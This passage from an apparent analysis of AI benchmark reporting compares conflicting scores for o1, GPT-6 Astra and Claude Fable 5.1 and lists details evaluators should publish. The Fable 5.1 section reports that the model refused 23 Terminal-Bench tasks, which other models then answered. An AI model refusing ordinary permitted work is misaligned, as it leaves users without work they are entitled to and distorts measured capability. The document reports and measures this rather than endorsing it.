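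Many leaderboards and papers rely on few runs, partly because of cost. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected figures for three frontier models, and one pass over SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 per model. Five passes would therefore cost about $3,600 to $4,700 per model.

Their own method saves money by stopping an attempt once a small classifier predicts the outcome with high confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of attempts early and predicted their outcomes with 95% accuracy. This saved a third of the input tokens and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. The savings could pay for more runs, but a score that includes predicted outcomes should be labeled as such, because a one-point error can be larger than one agent's lead over another.

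### Three pairs of scores

#### o1 on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's December 2024 system card gives o1 a score of 40.9%, slightly below o1-preview's 41.3%. In the February 2025 paper, OpenAI reports that o1 improved on o1-preview by 8.6%, which would put o1 near 50% if this means percentage points. The paper attributes its o1 results to the system card and describes the same Agentless method. A gap between 40.9% and nearly 50% is much too large to be chance, because the standard error of even a single run on 477 tasks is at most 2.3 points.

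The two o1 scores could differ because they come from different versions of the model. In the September 2024 card, a near-final version of o1-preview scored 28.4% and the final version scored 41.4%. But neither document states that the o1 scores came from different versions, so there is no basis for converting one o1 score into the other or treating them as two measurements of the same thing.

A third figure comes from an independent test by the researcher Alejandro Cuadron, in which o1 solved 30% of the tasks, compared with the 48.9% that OpenAI reported, according to The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general*. A change of scaffold alone can produce a gap larger than these 19 points, as it did for Devstral-2 in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, so the gap doesn't establish that OpenAI exaggerated. To test OpenAI's figure, someone would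 have to rerun the evaluation in Agentless, with the same 477 tasks and the same treatment of empty patches.

#### GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science

This benchmark asks an agent to carry out scientific investigations in a terminal. OpenAI reports a score of 64.6% for Astra, while Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 lists Astra at 68.1%. Unfavourable reporting of a rival's score is unlikely to explain the gap, since Anthropic's figure is the higher one. A difference in effort level is also unlikely to explain it, since OpenAI had already chosen the best result at any level.

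The gap of 3.5 points may be partly noise. Vellum, an AI software company, cites standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for other models on this benchmark. It also notes that Opus 5 scored 29.0% in Anthropic's setup and 30.0% on the public leaderboard, which uses three trials per task in Claude Code. However, the standard errors probably include variation from the choice of tasks, and both evaluations use the same tasks, which makes chance a less convincing explanation for the gap.

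The two Astra scores are close enough for a rough comparison, but neither release gives enough information to convert one to the other. Fable 5.2's score of 74.6% is 6.5 points above Anthropic's figure for Astra and 10.0 points above OpenAI's, so the exact size of its lead means little.

#### Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.02% when other Claude models answer the requests that Fable 5.1 refuses, and 79.03% when every task that used this fallback counts as a failure. Vals AI also reports that the fallback affected 23 of 267 tasks, so the scores can be converted to exact counts of 227 and 211 solved tasks. The fallback models therefore helped to solve 16 of the 23.

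Based on these counts, Fable 5.1 would have scored between 79.0% and 87.6% without refusals, depending on how many of the 23 refused tasks it solved. A rival's score of 83% would be below Fable 5.1's score with the fallback and above its score without it, and would not show which model is more capable.

### What to publish beside a score

Pass@1 alone does not determine pass@k, so evaluators have to publish more than an average. The details below would answer most of the questions in these examples.

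| Detail | What it allows a reader to do |
|---|---|
| Samples per problem, k, and the number of submissions | Tell a single attempt from the best of many |
| Number of runs and the standard error | Judge whether a lead could be chance |
| Tests or error messages available before submission | Separate the model's ability from help in selecting or repairing programs |
| Model version, scaffold, temperature and effort | Repeat the evaluation |
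| Limits on tokens, turns and time | See whether a limit caused failures |
| Counts of empty answers, refusals, fallbacks and reruns | Recalculate the score under a different rule |
| List of tasks used | Compare models on the tasks they share |
| Input tokens, output tokens and cost | Compare methods at equal spending |

Existing recommendations cover parts of this list. Those by Miller, by Zhou and colleagues, and by Kapoor and colleagues cover standard errors, repeated runs and token counts, and the *ThunderSync* protocol covers reruns and refusals. All of these come from research papers, and a company can release a model without following any of them.

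It would be most useful for papers to also publish the result of every attempt at every problem. Readers could then calculate pass@k or pass^k for any k up to the number of independent attempts, compare two models on the same tasks, and estimate how much scores vary between runs. These results would not correct for memorised answers. OpenAI found that models trained on SWE-bench Verified problems were more likely to solve them, because the training data included details that the tests required but the problem statements left out.
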